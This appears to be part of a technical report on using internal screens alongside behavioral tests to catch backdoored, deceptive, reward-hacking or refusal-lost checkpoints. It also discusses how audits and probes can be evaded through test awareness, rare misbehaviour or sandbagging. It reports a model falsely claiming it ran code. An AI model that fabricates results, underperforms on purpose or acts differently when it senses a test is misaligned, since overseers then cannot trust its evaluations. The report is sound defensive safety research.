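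Developers can also test a screen on failures from real training runs. Blank and colleagues found that after a stage of training on preferred and rejected responses, OLMo 3 became more likely to change its answers when a user objected. Fel and colleagues confirmed that a language-model judge rated fewer than 1% of the training examples as sycophantic, so a developer who read the data would probably have missed the problem. Checkpoints from before and after that stage would make a good test pair, because nobody designed the flaw with a detector in mind. Developers could collect similar pairs from their own past failures and report misses on these separately from misses on planted flaws. There may be too few pairs to prove that a screen's miss rate is low, but if a screen finds every planted backdoor and misses several of these real failures, it is probably detecting something about how researchers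 plant flaws.

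## Deciding which behavioral tests a screen can replace

A screen can save a developer from repeating an expensive behavioral test on every checkpoint, but no published screen makes any of those tests unnecessary. Anthropic ran about 4,100 automated investigations, each usually containing many conversations, to check Mythos 5.1 for misaligned behavior, so doing the same for 200 checkpoints would take about 820,000. A developer could instead audit a few dozen checkpoints and use screens to help choose them. How much the developer can trust that choice depends on the hazard being tested for.

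### What a flag justifies

| Hazard | Available screen | What a flag justifies | Behavioral test that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Weight statistics, or words recovered from the weight difference | Investigate, or reject if the model is easy to replace | Prompts containing the recovered words, and a comparison of outputs with the reference model |
| Lost refusals | Separation and direction of activations on harmful requests | Test sooner | At least 20 new harmful requests |
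| Emergent misalignment | Change in persona latents or persona vectors | Test sooner | Open-ended questions, some of them resembling the training data |
| Reward hacking | Activation monitor | Test sooner | Tasks with loopholes, including some absent from training |
| Dangerous capability | None established | Nothing | Long tasks with tools, and trials with experts |
| Strategic deception | Deception probes and readings of test awareness | Investigate | Audits in varied, realistic scenarios, and monitoring during use |

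Passing a screen can justify postponing a checkpoint's behavioral tests, but not skipping them. Researchers have measured most miss rates on a few dozen planted flaws, and some screens have no measured miss rate. False-positive rates are just as uncertain, so it rarely makes sense to reject a flagged checkpoint without testing it. One exception is a company choosing among many public adapters that do the same job, because it loses little by dropping a flagged one. Rejecting every flagged adapter also lets fewer unsafe models through than evaluating only the flagged adapters.

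Behavioral tests for lost refusals and backdoors are quick enough to run on every checkpoint. In Bulut's experiments, comparing a checkpoint's output probabilities with the reference model's found more backdoors than the weight summary did. A screen for either hazard is useful only if it catches models that pass the quick test.

Screens may help more with emergent misalignment. The toxic persona latent's activation can rise while a model still gives good answers to the standard questions, so a flagged checkpoint is a reason to write harder prompts. Deception probes are less dependable, because the developer has to guess what the model might be hiding before asking about it.

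### Why dangerous capabilities are the hardest case

A dangerous capability depends on what a model can achieve over many steps, with tools and often with people helping. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any mistake makes it fail. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of its attempts. At 99.9%, it finishes 90%. An internal measurement would have to detect that small difference in reliability, and also account for real agents noticing and repairing some of their mistakes.

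The same weights can also perform very differently with different software around them, but a screen that reads only the weights would give them the same score. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which the model had to make a piece of code run faster. Its best speedup was 190-fold with the standard setup and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup represents about 8 hours of expert work and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours.

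Trials with experts have a similar problem, because their results describe a group of people working with a model and can't be obtained by reading the model's activations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from Anthropic's trials of Mythos 5.2, in which specialists had 16 hours to complete a difficult scientific task. In one scenario, about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also had trouble with the product and its tools that Anthropic does not necessarily attribute to the model's ability.

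Behavioral tests of capability have serious limits too. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not use the tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. An internal measure that still worked when the tasks became too easy would be very useful, but there appears to be no published one.

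Developers can use a faster behavioral test instead. Anthropic's expert trials of Opus 4.6 took so long that it ran them on an earlier snapshot, using a version without safety training. It then compared scores on automated tests to argue that this snapshot had similar dangerous capabilities to the released model. A developer could do the same with intermediate checkpoints, running automated tests on several and expert trials on only one. The argument depends on how well the automated tests measure dangerous capabilities, and it weakens once models score near the maximum on them.

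### Models that pass behavioral tests but are easy to break

The case for internal checks is stronger when the concern is how easily someone could make a model unsafe. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) altered three open models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The altered models refused harmful requests in normal use but complied after a small, specific change to their activations.

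| Test | Original models | Altered models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered in normal use | 0–13% | 0–5% |
| Harmful requests answered when a small change is optimized for each request | 3–48% | 54–86% |
| Harmful fine-tuning needed before the model answers 80% of requests | 10–25 steps | 5 steps |

Random changes of the same size made the models comply with at most 12% of requests, so the altered models were not just sensitive to any disturbance. On ordinary requests, the altered models looked at least as safe as the originals. Standard jailbreak prompts didn't consistently distinguish them from the originals either, since the altered Llama was easier to jailbreak than its original and the altered Gemma was harder.

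This result also counts against passive internal checks. Jiang and colleagues trained a linear probe on each original model to separate refusals from harmful answers, then applied it unchanged to the altered version. Its AUROC was about 1 on both, which gave no sign of a problem. The probe read activations from the model's answers, and those answers were ordinary refusals. The researchers found the weakness only by changing the model's activations or weights and then judging what it wrote. Such a test needs internal access, but it is still partly behavioral, and it takes more compute than one forward pass per prompt.

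The finding matters most for developers who publish their weights, because anyone who downloads the model can alter its activations or fine-tune it. People who use a model only through an interface can't alter its activations, and they can fine-tune it only if the developer offers that. But they can search for jailbreaks. On Llama, an automated jailbreak search succeeded on 13 of 25 harmful requests against the altered model and 4 of 25 against the original. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that prompting alone is enough in general.

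They also don't claim that ordinary training produces such models. They ran the same tests on five released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one of which had its safety training removed. Of the other four, only Qwen2.5-7B showed a clear weakness. It answered 16 of 60 harmful requests when they pushed its activations in a harmful direction, compared with 8 when they pushed them in a random direction. Five models are too few to show how common the problem is, but a developer about to publish weights could reasonably add this test to the final evaluation.

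### When the model may recognize a test

Behavioral tests rely on a model acting the same way whether or not it is being tested. One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. A model can recognize a test without mentioning it, so its answers and written reasoning aren't enough to rule out test awareness.

A developer with internal access can try to reduce a model's awareness of being tested and see what changes. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic computed a direction for test awareness from two statements, one saying the assistant was being tested and the other saying it was having a conversation. Anthropic then reran its behavioral audit with this direction weakened. The model less often mentioned being tested, and its misaligned behavior increased moderately, mostly because it cooperated more with harmful requests and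 instructions. Weakening random directions had a much smaller effect.

This suggests that the ordinary audit may have made the model look somewhat safer than it is. Anthropic points out that suspecting a test may also be part of how the model recognizes misuse, in which case weakening the direction would remove some caution that the model would also have with real users. Misaligned behavior stayed near zero in three scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, but weakening the direction didn't remove all awareness of being tested. A tool that translates activations into words still found frequent signs of it in the blackmail scenario, even where the model's output didn't mention a test.

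The amount of awareness alone doesn't tell a developer how to adjust the results. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's internal readings from audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, the readings linked test awareness to a specific choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, the system card gives little or no indication of whether awareness made those choices better or worse. A developer would need an experiment like the one on Opus 4.6 to find out.

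A model that recognizes a test might also underperform on purpose. Anthropic checked for this in about 200 tasks run on successive snapshots of Opus 4.6, and found eight on which an earlier snapshot clearly outperformed a later one. Most had ordinary explanations, such as more frequent refusals. Anthropic had no clear explanation for two tasks on biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, but thought harmless variation was the likely cause. This comparison needs no access to the model's internals and little extra work once the scores exist, but Anthropic acknowledges that it could miss subtle underperformance.

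A model could also evade an audit by misbehaving very rarely. If it misbehaved in 1 of every 10,000 investigations, an audit of 4,100 investigations would have a 34% chance of including at least one case. Current models seem bad at acting at a chosen low rate. When Anthropic told Mythos 5.1 to take a harmless action 1% of the time, the model never took it in 4,000 attempts unless the prompt supplied a source of randomness or a procedure for creating one.

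### How Anthropic uses internal checks

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic researchers compared SAE latents between several checkpoints from late in training and inspected the latents that had changed most. Latents related to factual accuracy became more active on honesty tests, as intended, and nothing looked especially worrying. The same analysis of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had shown a large increase in test awareness. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a more automated version that sampled transcripts during training and checked latents for signs of deception, reward hacking and test awareness.

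For Mythos 5.1, behavioral monitoring came before the mechanistic check, the reverse of a screen. Monitoring flagged worrying transcripts, and a Claude-based investigator then examined the model's activations on them with a tool that describes activations in words. In one transcript, the model claimed that a program had won "in my runs", although it had no way to run code. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model represented the experiment as invented, which is evidence that the claim was more than a careless mistake. Most of the transcripts and all of the activations came from an early snapshot, so a developer can't assume that the released model would give the same readings.

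Anthropic presents these findings as evidence about how reliable its alignment assessment is. Neither card presents an internal score as grounds for rejecting a checkpoint or skipping a behavioral test. For Opus 4.6, the company based its conclusion about automating AI research mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had saturated most of the automated tests. OpenAI's work on the toxic persona latent shows what comparing checkpoints could detect, but it was research on deliberately misaligned models, so it isn't evidence of how OpenAI chooses a model for release.

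### What outside assessors need

An outside assessor can use a screen only if the developer provides the access it requires. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. The last column of the table applies these levels to the checks in the earlier sections.

| Level | What the assessor can use | Checks this allows |
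|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts, answers and sometimes written reasoning | Behavioral tests |
| Grey-box | Some internal data, such as token probabilities or activations | Output comparisons, probes and activation scans |
| White-box | Full access, including gradients and fine-tuning | Weight checks and tests of how easily fine-tuning removes refusals |

Many screens also need the same access to a reference model, and some need a set of clean fine-tunes for calibration. An assessor who receives only the release candidate could run a separation check but could not compute a weight difference.

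Outside assessors often get much less. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model's answers and visible reasoning. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and arranged an interview with a staff member. METR could not have run any of the internal checks with this information. For Mythos 5.2, METR again worked through an interface and tested an early snapshot.

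Developers may want to limit access because token probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and architecture, and an assessor who can fine-tune a model may learn how to defeat its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting assessors run certain internal analyses through a controlled interface, without giving them the weights.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues believe their three levels of access match the code's three standards, with white-box access corresponding to "more innovative" practice. But a right to inspect activations doesn't mean an inspection can replace a behavioral test. In applying its safety framework to Opus 4.6, Anthropic treated a dangerous capability as ruled out if the model fell short of a set level of performance on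 a task. An activation score can't show that the model fell short, although the executives who make the final decision consider all the evidence and could take the score into account. A developer should therefore assume it still has to run the behavioral tests named in its framework, unless the framework or a regulator explicitly allows a substitute.

### A plan for 200 checkpoints

Suppose a training run produces 200 checkpoints, of which 4 are unsafe. The developer has a screen with the error rates from the earlier examples and an agent evaluation that costs $800 per checkpoint.

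| Checkpoints | What the developer runs |
|---|---|
| All 200 | The screen, 20 harmful requests and an output comparison |
| About 8 flagged | The agent evaluation, plus prompts aimed at whatever the screen detected |
| 32 of the 192 unflagged, chosen at random | The same agent evaluation |
| 10 of those 32, spread across the run | Automated tests of dangerous capabilities |
| The release candidate | The full evaluation, including long agent tasks and expert trials |

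At the speeds Messenger measured on models of up to 9 billion parameters, scanning the activations of all 200 checkpoints would take 1 to 2 hours, and running the harmful requests would take 7 to 10 hours. The screen would flag about 3 of the 4 unsafe checkpoints and 4 or 5 safe ones. The 40 agent evaluations would cost $32,000, compared with $160,000 for evaluating every checkpoint. The capability tests and the full evaluation of the candidate would cost extra.

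When the screen flags a checkpoint, the developer investigates it. If behavioral tests confirm a problem, the developer discards the checkpoint and tests its neighbors in the run, which probably share the flaw. If the tests find no problem, the developer can still use the checkpoint for research but shouldn't release it until someone has explained the flag. Graders should not know which checkpoints the screen flagged, because they may examine those more closely and make the screen look more accurate than it is.

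Testing the 32 unflagged checkpoints shows whether the screen is missing many flaws. To choose them, the developer divides all 192 unflagged checkpoints, in training order, into 32 groups of 6 and picks one at random from each group. Any 11 consecutive unflagged checkpoints include a complete group, so a flaw that persists through 11 in a row must be present in at least one tested checkpoint.

Each unsafe checkpoint found in this sample represents about 6 unsafe checkpoints among all the unflagged ones. Suppose the developer finds one in the sample and has confirmed that 3 of the flagged checkpoints are unsafe. The screen then missed an estimated 6 of 9 unsafe checkpoints, a miss rate of 67%. An estimate based on one case is very imprecise, but it would be a good reason to stop relying on the screen and test more of the unflagged checkpoints.

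Finding none is weaker evidence than it seems. If u unflagged checkpoints are unsafe and the evaluation never misses,

chance that the sample contains none of them ≤ (5/6)^u.

The probability of drawing a clean sample is 5.4% if 16 checkpoints are unsafe and 4.5% if 17 are, so a clean sample rules out 17 unsafe checkpoints at the 95% level but not 16. A larger clean sample would lower this bound.

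| Unflagged checkpoints tested | Cost | Unsafe checkpoints that a clean sample can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | $25,600 | 16 of 192 |
| 64 | $51,200 | 7 of 192 |
| 96 | $76,800 | 4 of 192 |

If the evaluation catches only 90% of unsafe checkpoints, the first figure rises from 16 to 18. It rises further if the evaluation tends to miss the same checkpoints as the screen. A sample of 32 can therefore show that a screen is failing badly, but it can't show that the miss rate is low. The developer can combine results from several training runs if neither the screen nor its threshold has changed.

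The release candidate gets the full evaluation whatever its score. It will reach the most users, so a missed problem would do the most harm. The developer may also have chosen it partly because it scored well, which makes a pass less informative. The score also doesn't measure dangerous capabilities. If the candidate changes after the evaluation, for example through another round of safety training, the developer has to decide which tests to repeat. A checkpoint that employees will use as an agent, with access to company files and computers, needs its own review before they start, even if the developer doesn't plan to release it.
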